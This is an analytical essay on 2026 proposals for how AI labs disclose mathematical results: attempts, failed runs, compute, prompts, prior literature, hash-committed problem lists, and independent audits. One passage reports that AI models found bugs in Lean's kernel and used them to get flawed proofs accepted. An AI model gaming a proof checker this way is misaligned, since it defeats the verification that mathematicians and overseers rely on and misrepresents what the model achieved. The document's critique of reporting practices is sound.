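There seems to be no direct evidence that disclosure makes long-range AI forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's tests of trends compare different curves fitted to the same scores, so they can't show what forecasters would gain from knowing the compute or the attempts. Nesov changed several estimates after Anthropic's statement, but nobody outside the company can yet confirm that the new ones are more accurate. A proper test would give two groups of forecasters the same announcements, tell only one group about the attempts and the compute, and later compare how accurate their forecasts were. Such a test could produce an answer within a year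 for predictions about the next six months, but it would take decades for predictions about 2047 or 2050.

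## Reporting standards proposed for AI results

In 2026 mathematicians and AI researchers proposed several sets of non-binding rules for what labs should disclose when they publish an AI result. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) gave labs the most specific advice. It did so a week before OpenAI released its 372 results, so outsiders can compare what the group asked for with what the company did.

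### How the advisory group began

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026).

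Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration and belongs to the advisory group, says the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration. Only its nine members take part in its conversations. Apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives them technical and legal support.

Hairer thought labs might ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on the post, doubted that advising labs was useful, because they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. Hairer's best argument for joining was that mathematicians who refused to tell labs how to do better could hardly complain afterwards.

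Buzzi is right that OpenAI didn't need an advisory group to tell it to cite earlier papers. But the labs did need new rules for reporting failures on thousands of problems. Academic standards don't cover this because no human mathematician attempts 4,000 problems in a few weeks.

### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI's survey asked about OpenAI's announcement of more than 100 results without details. The group received over 600 replies and reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views are the most likely to respond, so the replies are only rough evidence of what mathematicians in general want.

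The document opens with the request that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The remaining advice is for labs that continue. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, that person should follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If the people who prompted the model do not understand the proof, AGMAI wants the lab to publish:

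- the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation
- an account of how the lab came to use AI on that problem
- for a large batch of results, how the lab chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve
- a formal proof where possible, or a clear statement of how much of the proof the lab has formalised
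- citations of earlier papers with related ideas, even if the model found the ideas independently

The lab should also write up each proof in the style of an ordinary paper and deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of later changes. AGMAI also encourages labs to release the model's unedited first output.

Following this list would have filled most of the gaps in OpenAI's August announcement. Asking labs to explain how they came to use AI on a problem is a particularly good idea, because the explanation could reveal that a lab chose the problem after hearing that someone else had made progress on it.

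AGMAI's list does not include the number of attempts at each problem. A lab could run its model 100 times on a problem, publish the prompt, time and cost of the one successful run, and still satisfy the list.

Labs also have a lot of freedom in deciding which problems are of "comparable difficulty". Suppose a model solves 10 problems out of 200, and the lab then decides that 150 of the 190 it failed on were harder than the ones it solved. The lab would report 40 comparable failures, for a success rate of 20% instead of 5%. It would be safer to publish the whole list of problems and let mathematicians judge the difficulty.

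The failure count applies only to large batches, and the whole list applies only to proofs that nobody responsible for them understands. In May, OpenAI released a single result on unit distances after nine outside mathematicians had worked through the proof. Under AGMAI's rules, the company could probably have treated it as an ordinary paper and disclosed neither the cost nor the failures. These limits make sense for a group mainly concerned with human understanding of mathematics, but an outsider judging the model needs to know the cost and the failures whether or not somebody understands the proof.

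### How far OpenAI followed the advice

In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice and public recommendations.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released in October |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | Described only as an "internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
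| Time and cost for each result | An average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried in total |
| How the lab chose the problems | No explanation, according to the mathematician Henry Wilton |
| Formal proofs where possible | Lean proofs for 300 of 719 manuscripts |
| Citations of related work | Citations, with a promise to improve them in future releases |
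| A repository that no lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with a public history of changes |

AGMAI's recommendations probably had some effect. After the group asked for failures to be reported, OpenAI disclosed the number of problems tried, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) included in its opening summary. But the Fields medallists and thousands of other mathematicians were also pressing the company, so the group's advice may not have been the only reason for the disclosure.

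OpenAI mostly gave totals and averages where AGMAI had asked for details of each result. Readers can use those figures to estimate a success rate. But a mathematician who wants to know how the model solved a particular problem will find help only for the ten problems that have a prompt and a summary.

A model name would also have helped, even for an unreleased model, because outsiders could have linked later results to the same system. Labs should give a version as well, because the o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and the o3 it released in April 2025 were different models.

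OpenAI said it was still looking for a community-run repository that met AGMAI's guidelines. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. AGMAI had also asked labs for funding, but wanted existing non-profit institutions to decide how to spend it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would decide.

AGMAI's first principle is that labs should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. By late October, the group was publicly criticising OpenAI for holding back a result whose formalisation was complete, so the company was willing to take only some advice.

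### The Leiden and Fields medallists' declarations

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June, before most of the year's big announcements. It came out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group then spent eight months writing it and collecting comments from mathematicians. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes disclosing AI use as one of the declaration's most important recommendations.

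The working group wants mathematicians to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. It expects the section's form to change over time and does not specify what it should contain. An author could reasonably claim to have complied by naming a model and stating roughly how much computing it used, without mentioning the number of attempts.

Under the proposed standards, authors should search for the earlier work that made a result possible, because AI models often fail to cite it. If they can't find a satisfactory attribution, they should say so in the paper. Readers would then know that a missing citation might mean an incomplete search, and would be less likely to mistake an old idea for a new one.

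Alper, Barany and their colleagues also criticise the practice of announcing results in press releases or blog posts without a paper or the other information scientists need to evaluate them. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards the declaration sets for individuals. They advise policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The Fields medallists' declaration contains much less about disclosure. Its signatories complain that labs often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. They do not mention compute, attempts or failures. The signatories thought the matter was urgent, and Tao regretted that they had not had time for the kind of consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration.

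The less detailed declaration seems to have influenced OpenAI more, as the company announced its work with AGMAI only ten days later. The names of 25 Fields medallists, published just after the dispute over Navier–Stokes, may have worried the company more than a careful list of recommendations.

### A checklist with a field for failures

Some researchers have proposed more complete standards. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics by Tao and others, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles, includes a checklist with seven fields:

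- the exact problem, and any difference between it and the formal statement
- what a proof checker verified, including software versions and assumptions
- the models, prompts, tools, compute and rules for when to stop
- the targets attempted, the failed or excluded branches of the work, the proofs that the checker rejected, and the denominator
- the location of the code, logs and proofs, and what is missing from them
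- what people contributed, and who is responsible for the final claim
- how the researchers searched for earlier work, and what outside reviewers have said

Researchers should fill in every field or mark it as not applicable, so that readers can see what is missing. The fourth field, which the survey calls "outcome accounting", is separate because excluded runs affect the success rate, the cost and the chance of reproducing a result. The survey cites audits that found many evaluations of AI agents leave out runs that failed, crashed or never started.

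First Proof's June test shows how much a success rate can depend on how one crashed run is counted. ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems and returned no answer for one of the others because of server errors. Readers who know about the crash can calculate a success rate of 67% if they leave out the missing answer, 60% if they count it as a failure, and 70% if they count it as the success that the organisers thought plausible.

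Software versions matter because proof checkers can have bugs. Boldt notes that AI models have found bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and used them to get flawed proofs accepted. If a lab states which version it used, others can tell whether a bug found later might affect the proof.

The survey also distinguishes three ways of reproducing a result: recompiling the formal proof, running the same process again and reconstructing the mathematical argument independently. For OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, outsiders could recompile the proof and reconstruct the argument. They could also rerun the published prompt, but they could not be sure they were repeating the same process because, as Boldt points out, OpenAI did not reveal the model version. For the ten Astra results, they had no prompt to run. A lab that calls its work "reproducible" should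 therefore say which of the three it means.

Completing the checklist for hundreds of results would take a lot of work, although software could record most of the runs, prompts and costs automatically. Human contributions are harder to record, and the survey leaves open whether researchers can keep a full history of who did what without making collaboration impractical.

### Publishing prompts and harnesses

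Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, makes the strongest case for publishing the exact model version, the prompts and any harness. Boldt fears that without these details, prompting could become a secret art, like the method for solving cubic equations that sixteenth-century mathematicians hid. Other mathematicians could then check new theorems but would not learn how to find more.

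A lab employee can announce a result while disclosing little about it. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media without explaining it. Anyone could verify it, but the post did not describe how a model had found it. On the same day, Aaron Lou reported that an internal OpenAI model had independently found essentially the same counterexample, and he released the prompt.

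One objection is that these requirements would be unfair, since journals don't ask other mathematicians to explain how they found a proof. Boldt replies that people who use AI do much less of the work and should face a higher burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers. This reply is convincing for formal proofs, which save referees a great deal of checking, but less so for prompts, which don't make a proof easier to referee. The better reason to publish prompts is that other people can learn from them and test how often they work.

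Boldt does not ask for the number of attempts or a list of failed problems. Outsiders can partly make up for this by running the prompt themselves if the model is public. They can't do this with an internal model, and the published prompt could be the only one of 50 that worked.

### Describing each stage separately

"The AI proved the theorem" can mean that a model supplied one lemma in a human proof or that it worked without help for days. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, therefore ask authors to describe the use of AI separately at each stage of a project. They developed their scheme for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but think it applies to mathematics more widely.

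| Stage | Least use of AI, or weakest check | Most use of AI, or strongest check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People supply the exact problem | AI finds the question with only broad guidance |
| Finding the solution | A short prompt | An automated harness |
| Checking the reasoning | Nobody has checked all of it | A proof assistant such as Lean has checked it |
| Checking any computation | Ordinary numerical evidence | An independently repeated or formally verified calculation |
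| Writing the explanation | People write or reorganise it | AI writes it |

Tian and Narayanan separate the reasoning from the computation because a correct calculation cannot make a faulty argument valid. Suppose a model generates an argument that any counterexample to a conjecture must be smaller than one million, and a program then correctly checks every number up to one million and finds none. The conjecture remains unproved until someone verifies the argument for that limit.

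They advise against stating what percentage of a result came from AI. A person might spend an hour finding the decisive idea while a model writes 100 pages of routine steps. That person contributed little of the text but perhaps most of the originality, so a single percentage would be meaningless unless the authors explained what it measured. A short description of who did what is more useful.

Writing should be a separate stage because a correct proof can be hard to read. *From Solvers to Research* reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems in First Proof's October test but received full marks for exposition on only four.

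The categories are too broad to replace figures for compute and attempts. A single agent that can run a program and the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes both count as an automated harness. A model that succeeded on its first run would get the same classification as one that succeeded on its thousandth.

### Two audits of AI companies' claims

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 61 claims about AI models' performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The audit used a six-part test of whether outsiders could verify each claim using only the information released with it.

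Only about 13 of the 61 claims (21%) passed. The failures had three main causes: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the material needed to evaluate the claim. OpenAI's announcements contain examples of all three. The phrase "needed to find solutions to these problems" made its $2,000 figure unclear, it reported Astra's FrontierMath score without the number of attempts, and most outsiders could not see the benchmark's problems.

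A claim that fails this test may still be true, since the audit measured only whether readers could check the claims. The audit was also a small proof of concept with a custom scoring system. Even if the 61 claims had been a random sample, the share of verifiable claims could plausibly have been anywhere from 13% to 33%.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* reported a less severe result, using a larger sample and a different scale. Of 412 claims in model descriptions and evaluation reports, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. The two audits used different documents and standards, which could explain the gap between 21% and 38.1%. In both, well under half of the claims met the highest standard.

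Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the three main causes of failure. Companies could word their claims more clearly and publish their full test procedure with very little effort. Giving outsiders access is harder, because publishing a private benchmark's questions would spoil it for later models. Instead, an independent tester with access to the questions could check the company's claim.

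### How the proposals compare

The table covers the six proposals that deal with mathematics. They agree most about citing earlier work, which mathematicians already expect of one another, and least about reporting attempts and failures. Only *From Solvers to Research* has a field for each of the six items, but its checklist doesn't explicitly require the number of attempts at each problem. STREAM, the standard for dangerous-capability tests, does require the number of runs.

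| Proposal | Compute | Attempts | Failed runs | Human assistance | Prompts | Prior literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGMAI | Time and estimated cost of each result | Not requested | Number of comparable unsolved problems, for large batches | How the lab came to use AI on the problem | Yes | Search for related ideas and cite them |
| Leiden Declaration | In a general disclosure section | Not requested | Not requested | Only the use of tools | Not specifically | Search, cite and admit any gaps |
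| Fields medallists | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Criticism of missing citations |
| *From Solvers to Research* | Yes | Targets attempted and search budget | Yes, including excluded runs | Yes, including selection and corrections | Yes | Search procedure and outside review |
| Boldt | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Partly, through the prompts and harness | Yes | Connections to other work |
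| Tian and Narayanan | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Yes, at each stage | Only the type of prompting | Where it helps explain what the AI did |

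## A disclosure standard drawn from the cases

Between December 2024 and October 2026, labs repeatedly left the same few facts out of their announcements. The table lists each omission and how far it could mislead a reader.

| Missing fact | Where | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | The 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's mathematical results of May to October 2026, Astra's FrontierMath score | If each October success took ten runs, the rate falls from 9.3% per problem to 0.9% per run |
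| Number of problems tried | OpenAI's results of May, July and August 2026 | Ten successes could mean a success rate of 50% or 2% |
| Cost of failed runs | OpenAI's results of August and October 2026 | In Epoch AI's test of Astra, all runs together cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest successful ones |
| Earlier literature | OpenAI's claims of October 2025, July 2026 and August 2026 | In October 2025, "previously unsolved" problems already had published solutions |
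| Exact model version and settings | o3 on FrontierMath | 25% announced, about 10% for the released model |
| Scores of discarded versions | Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Roughly 10 to 20 rating points from luck alone |
| Funding | o3 on FrontierMath | No known effect on the score |

Announcements most often left out the number of attempts per problem, but omitting the failed problems and their cost probably misled readers most. Without that information, a reader's estimate can be wrong by a factor of 25 or 100, and nothing else in the announcement lets the reader correct it. FrontierMath's funding was the only case of secrecy about funding, and it looked worse, but nobody has shown that it changed a score. The clearest false claim, the October 2025 post about GPT-5, resulted from neglecting the literature.

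### Ten items to disclose

The standard below keeps most of the items in the existing checklists for mathematics and adds training compute, funding and the number of attempts at each problem.

| Item | What the lab states | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and success criterion | What the model did, how the lab judged success and when it fixed that test | Primary outcome |
| Problems | Every problem the model received, and how the lab chose them | Register of all trials |
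| Attempts | Runs on each problem, what they shared and the rule for stopping | Planned number of patients and stopping rule |
| Inference compute | Tokens and cost of all runs, with the failures shown separately | None |
| Training compute | A range, and the stages of training it covers | None |
| Human assistance | What people did at each stage | Who gave the treatment, and how |
| Model, prompts and harness | Exact version, full prompts, and code or a detailed description | Drug, dose and schedule |
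| Failures and withdrawals | The outcome for every problem, and a dated log of corrections | Flow diagram and posted results |
| Prior literature | How the lab searched, and the closest earlier work | Review of earlier trials |
| Funding and conflicts | Who paid for the test, and who saw the problems beforehand | Funding statement |

A lab could fill in most of these fields from its own records in an afternoon, but deciding exactly what each field covers is harder.

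### The claim and the list of problems

A success criterion is precise enough if two strangers who apply it to the same output will reach the same verdict. "The model outputs a Lean proof of the statement in the list" meets this test. OpenAI's October phrase "resolve or make substantial progress" does not, because the success rate could be 5.9% or 9.3% depending on how a reader interprets it. "Glycaemic control" in a trial register is vague in the same way. For formal proofs, a computer can apply the criterion. AGMAI asks for a "challenge file" with each Lean proof, which contains the statement to be proved, so that a program can compare it with the theorem the model proved. If a lab wrote this file before the first run, it could not replace the theorem with a weaker one unnoticed.

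Results rarely divide neatly into successes and failures. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a system that searched papers for open questions in one branch of mathematics and tried to answer them. The label "solved" soon proved too coarse, so the paper uses six labels instead: full solution, counterexample, partial result, conditional result (which depends on an unproved step), answer already in the literature, and possible gap in an earlier proof. A lab could adopt these labels unchanged, provided it decides before the first run which ones count as success.

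A problem should go on the list when the lab first asks the model to solve it, and stay there even if the lab later loses interest. The lab should also describe any filter it applied before that point. When Acuaviva and Acuaviva extended their search to 34,890 papers, they found 42,483 passages that seemed to pose open problems. A lab could have a model skim all of these and choose the 100 that looked easiest. The success rate on those 100 would be genuine, but it would be little help in predicting the success rate on the other 42,383.

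### Attempts and compute

An attempt begins when a model receives a problem without any output from earlier runs, and ends when it submits an answer or reaches its limit. If a later run starts from the notes of an earlier one, both belong to the same attempt. The statement can be short. For example, Epoch AI reports that it runs each model four times on each of its open problems, with up to one million output tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search.

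The stopping rule matters because a lab that stops at its first success will tend to overstate the success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each run and the lab keeps going until it succeeds. If the first run works, the lab can report a success rate of 100%. If it takes two runs, the lab can report 50%, and so on. On average, the reported rate would be about 26%. The lab can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by starting a new count after the first success. OpenAI did something close to this when it went back to measure how often its models could solve the unit distance problem.

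The inference compute figure should cover every run on every listed problem, along with checking, formalising and writing up. The lab should give it in tokens and convert it to dollars at a published price. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement is a good example because it gave separate figures for the problem the model solved and for everything it tried.

Labs can report training compute as a range, but it should be narrow, because a threefold error can make a doubling from better algorithms look like a sixfold gain. A reasonable rule is that the top should be no more than twice the bottom, as in "4 to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, including later training and synthetic data". Anthropic's "fewer than 10²⁶" was useful but had no lower end. Labs should also give an equally narrow range for the previous model, because forecasters need both to work out how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

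### People, prompts and software

Human assistance includes choosing the problem and anything people do in response to the model's output. A suggestion to retry a promising strategy counts even if it contains no mathematics, so OpenAI was right to mention such suggestions in its February account of First Proof. This kind of help is easy to overlook. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's July work on cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody had rejected the model's earlier ideas.

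Acuaviva and Acuaviva show how specific a statement about human help can be. Besides the automated search, they gave a model five harder problems chosen by mathematicians. They report that the original output for four of these was essentially correct and mostly needed editing. For the fifth, the model had found the right structure, but people had to reorganise the proof and work out steps it had only indicated. They put the original outputs online, so readers can compare them with the finished proofs.

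The lab should give the model's name and version, even if the name is only an internal code, so that outsiders can tell which results came from the same system. It should also publish the prompts in full and distinguish raw output from summaries. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI called ten compressed summaries "reasoning traces", a term that implies a record of the model's actual reasoning.

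The Decoder reported that after the 2025 Olympiad, critics also wanted to know the architecture and training data of OpenAI's model. The standard leaves out architecture because an outsider can estimate a success rate without knowing it. It includes training data because a model may have seen the answer. The lab should say whether it searched the data for the problems, their solutions and other people's unpublished drafts, and what it found. OpenAI could have answered Tristan Buckmaster's question about his Codex sessions this way.

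### Failures, earlier work and money

The lab should give every problem on its list one of the labels it fixed in advance, and state how much of the output people have checked. In Acuaviva and Acuaviva's main run, 228 supposed full solutions and counterexamples still needed human review. Of the 41 results already reviewed, 31 passed and ten failed. At the same rate, about 170 of the 228 would pass, but the researchers chose which results to review, so the true number could be quite different.

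A log of corrections should also show which results depend on one another, so that readers don't count one mistake as several. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

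The lab should state where and when it searched the prior literature and which earlier result came closest. Acuaviva and Acuaviva's system recorded 256 questions as already answered in the literature, more than the 228 it claimed to have answered itself. For 116 of the 256, the answer followed from a known theorem only after the system had restated the question, so a search for the original wording would probably have missed it.

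A funding statement should name everyone who paid for the test, owns the problems or had access to them beforehand, and state whether the tester needed anyone's permission to publish. The last requirement comes from the FrontierMath case, in which Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had funded the benchmark.

### Registering a secret list

A lab may not want to publish its list of problems in advance, since competitors could start work on them. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, which is a short code calculated from the file, and release the list later. Readers can then confirm that the list hasn't changed, because the same file always gives the same code and changing even a comma gives a different one.

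*Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes the procedure. To commit to a list v, the lab chooses a long random number n, attaches it to the list and publishes the hash:

C = H(v | n)

When the runs are over, the lab publishes v and n. Anybody can then calculate the hash and check that it equals C.

Such a scheme needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines for AI audits. It must be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about the list, and binding, meaning that the lab cannot feasibly find a second list that fits the same C. The random number hides the list. Without it, a competitor who suspected that a lab was working on the Riemann hypothesis could hash a file containing only that problem and see whether the codes matched.

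The file should contain the success criterion, the number of runs, the budget and the model version as well as the problems. Otherwise the lab could keep the same problems but change everything else.

Anthropic already uses hashes for security flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. It publishes a hash of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and releases the details later. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. A register of capability claims would need the same rule. But the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records, and can be earlier than the day it calculated or posted the hash. The date is essential for a preregistered list, so somebody outside the lab would have to record it. The ledger also contains only flaws that the model found, so readers can't calculate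 a success rate from it.

A lab could still cheat by registering many lists. Suppose it registers 100 lists with one problem on each, and its model solves ten of the problems. The lab can reveal only those ten lists, whose hashes will all match, and announce that its model solved ten out of ten preregistered problems.

Auction designers have studied the same trick. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), bidders commit to secret bids and reveal them afterwards. A dishonest auctioneer can commit to many fake bids, wait for the real ones, and reveal only the fakes that help. The paper proposes that anyone who commits to a bid and does not reveal it pay a fine to the winner. The auctioneer can still make fake bids, so most of the paper is about how large the fine has to be.

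A register of AI claims could do without fines if it required each lab to state publicly how many problems each hash covers, and counted any problem the lab had not revealed by a deadline as a failure. The lab with 100 lists would then have a success rate of 10%. This works only if the lab registers everything under its own name.

A hash proves that a list existed on a certain date, but the lab could still have run the model and seen the results before registering the list. Somebody would have to examine the lab's records to check.

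### A flow diagram for an AI claim

Clinical trial reports include a flow diagram that accounts for every patient, and a lab could account for every problem in the same way. In an invented example, a lab gave the model three runs on each problem, and each run cost $100 on average.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Considered | 600 |
| Left out before any run (already answered, or no exact statement) | 100 |
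| Given to the model | 500 |
| – All three runs crashed | 12 |
| – No solution submitted | 440 |
| – Solution submitted | 48 |
| Of the 48: rejected by Lean or by referees | 14 |
| Of the 48: proved something weaker or different | 9 |
| Of the 48: already in the literature | 5 |
| Of the 48: new and complete | 20 |
| Chosen for the announcement | 10 |

The lab could announce ten solved problems at $100 each, counting only the successful runs. A reader can work out from the diagram that the model found new and complete solutions to 20 of the 500 problems it received (4%), and that all 1,500 runs cost $150,000, or $7,500 for each of the 20. A mathematician checking the model's answers will care more that only 20 of the 48 submitted solutions (42%) were new and complete.

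Anthropic publishes real figures of this kind for its security work. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked. Maintainers had fixed 629. The 94.2% applies only to the 17% of findings that the firms reviewed. Because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws for review, the other 31,590 findings could be more or less reliable.

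### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The comparison works well for selective reporting. A drug company that publishes only its favourable trials and a lab that announces only the problems it solved both tell outsiders about successes but not the total number of attempts, and both can do so without stating anything false. The comparison works less well in four other respects.

Unreported failures can change what a drug trial's results mean, but they do not make a Lean proof less valid. A lab that claims only to have proved a theorem should therefore give readers the proof, the earlier literature and an honest account of who did the work. If it presents the theorem as evidence of what its model can do, it should also have to disclose its attempts, failures and compute. Labs nearly always present theorems this way, since they name the model in the headline.

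Runs are also cheap. In First Proof's June test, ChatGPT proved one lemma for $11. A clinical trial takes years and exposes patients to risk, so its organisers can reasonably write a plan first. But a researcher may try a dozen prompts in a morning to see what happens, and registering each one would be absurd. A better rule would distinguish exploration from testing. A lab could explore freely, report the number and total cost of its exploratory runs, and register a list only when it wants to publish a success rate. Registered Reports treat unplanned analyses similarly.

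The third difference is that no regulator has to approve a capability claim before a lab can sell the model. The FDA has complete files on antidepressant trials because companies must submit them before they can market a drug. The rules for releasing AI models deal with dangerous capabilities, so a lab can announce a theorem or a benchmark record without showing anyone its failed runs.

Models also go out of date much faster than drugs. US law gives clinical trial sponsors a year to post results, which is tolerable for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for decades. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a different version four months later. If labs had a year to disclose their failures, the disclosures would usually describe a model no longer in use. Labs should therefore disclose failures on the day of the announcement.

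### Objections

Labs will object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, which is a fair point for some items. A good harness can be worth a lot of money, and a competitor could copy it in a day. But a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the number of problems and attempts. Training compute is more sensitive, yet Anthropic disclosed an upper limit even though one of its founders saw a drawback. A lab that has to keep a prompt or a harness secret could give it to an auditor and tell the public what it withheld and why.

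The burden of record-keeping is a weaker objection. Acuaviva and Acuaviva, two researchers using commercially available OpenAI models, did not set out to measure a success rate. Their system still kept 1,127 records, because its agents had to note the outcome of each attempt so that other agents would not repeat it. A lab that runs thousands of agents needs such records for its own purposes. For small claims, a disclosure can be very short. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) needed only two sentences to list everything a model had done for the essay, including supplying words that the author could define but not recall.

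It can be hard to say where one attempt ends and another begins. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a lab could call that one attempt or 10,000. Acuaviva and Acuaviva's 925 "attempt records" include literature searches and quick looks at a paper as well as serious attempts that failed. No definition will settle every case, which is a good reason to require labs to disclose total compute as well as the number of attempts. A lab could report fewer attempts by counting all the Navier–Stokes agents as one, but the total would still be 130 billion tokens.

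Labs could also game the standard, for example by padding the list with easy problems. If the lab in the flow diagram added 100 trivial problems and solved them all, its success rate would rise from 4% to 20%. Readers can spot this if they can see the list, so the lab must publish the problems themselves, not just the number of them. Runs that a lab keeps out of its records are much harder to detect.

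The most serious worry is that labs and researchers will suffer for being honest. Acuaviva and Acuaviva point out that if mathematicians value a theorem less because AI helped prove it, and can't easily detect that help, researchers who disclose it are at a disadvantage to those who don't. The loss could be greatest for young researchers, whose careers may depend on a few results. They add that some people may keep their best ideas away from AI to avoid losing credit. They would prefer mathematicians to judge a theorem on its merits, however it was found, while still requiring openness about the process.

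That answer works for a mathematician applying for a job, but readers of a capability claim need to judge the process. OpenAI's disclosed rate of 9% looks poor next to a competitor's list of successes with no rate. Readers can change this by assuming that an undisclosed rate is low. Suppose two labs each announce ten solved problems, and only one discloses that it tried 200, a rate of 5%. If readers assume that the other lab's rate was lower, that lab will gain by disclosing any rate above 5%. Soon only the labs with the worst rates would have a reason to keep quiet. This depends on readers trusting the disclosed figures, so somebody has to check them.

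### Who could check and enforce the standard

Labs currently choose what to disclose. AGMAI, whose recommendations OpenAI partly followed, says on its website that it has no decision-making power at any AI company. OpenAI has promised to update its standards for disclosing major scientific advances, but it can decide what those standards are.

The most encouraging precedent comes from medical journals. When their editors refused to publish unregistered trials, registrations rose by 73% in five months. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and wants academics to treat it as part of the research instead of a chore. This would work for university researchers, who need publications. It would affect a lab much less if the lab can post 722 papers in its own repository and have newspapers report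 them the next day. Editors would also have to check what authors tell them, which the leading medical journals often failed to do when authors switched the outcomes of their trials.

Benchmark operators have more influence over labs, because a lab that wants an independent score has to accept their conditions. First Proof required entrants to let it publish their code and logs, and ARC Prize refused to give o3 an official score when most of the answers were missing. Operators also choose the problems, count the attempts and set the budget themselves, so they don't have to trust the lab's figures. But an operator that depends on a lab for funding, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, may find it hard to insist on conditions the lab dislikes.

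Journals and benchmark operators can't see a lab's internal records, so they can't find runs that the lab has left out. A lab would have to admit auditors to make that possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. It argues that publishing more is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders may need expert help to interpret the rest. It also notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The proposal does not cover theorems or benchmark records, but auditors could use the same methods to check how many runs a lab made.

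Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

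In a first-level audit of a capability claim, the auditor might recalculate the success rate from the lab's own logs. At the second level, the auditor could also interview staff, inspect randomly chosen runs and compare the logs with the lab's records of how it allocated its computers. If a lab reported 300 billion tokens but had assigned enough chips to produce three trillion, the auditor would ask how the lab had used the remaining capacity. There might be an innocent explanation, and a determined lab could falsify both sets of records, but hiding failed runs would be much harder.

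Auditors can also become too close to the companies they audit, especially if those companies pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. These are sensible precautions. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but that doesn't weaken the case for it.

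Regulators could make the standard compulsory. Laws against false advertising are a poor substitute, since most of the misleading announcements contained only true figures. A better model is the 2007 US law on drug trials, which sets out what sponsors must report and by when. Legislators who copied it would also need to make sure someone enforced the penalties, since there is no record of the FDA ever fining a sponsor for failing to report results.

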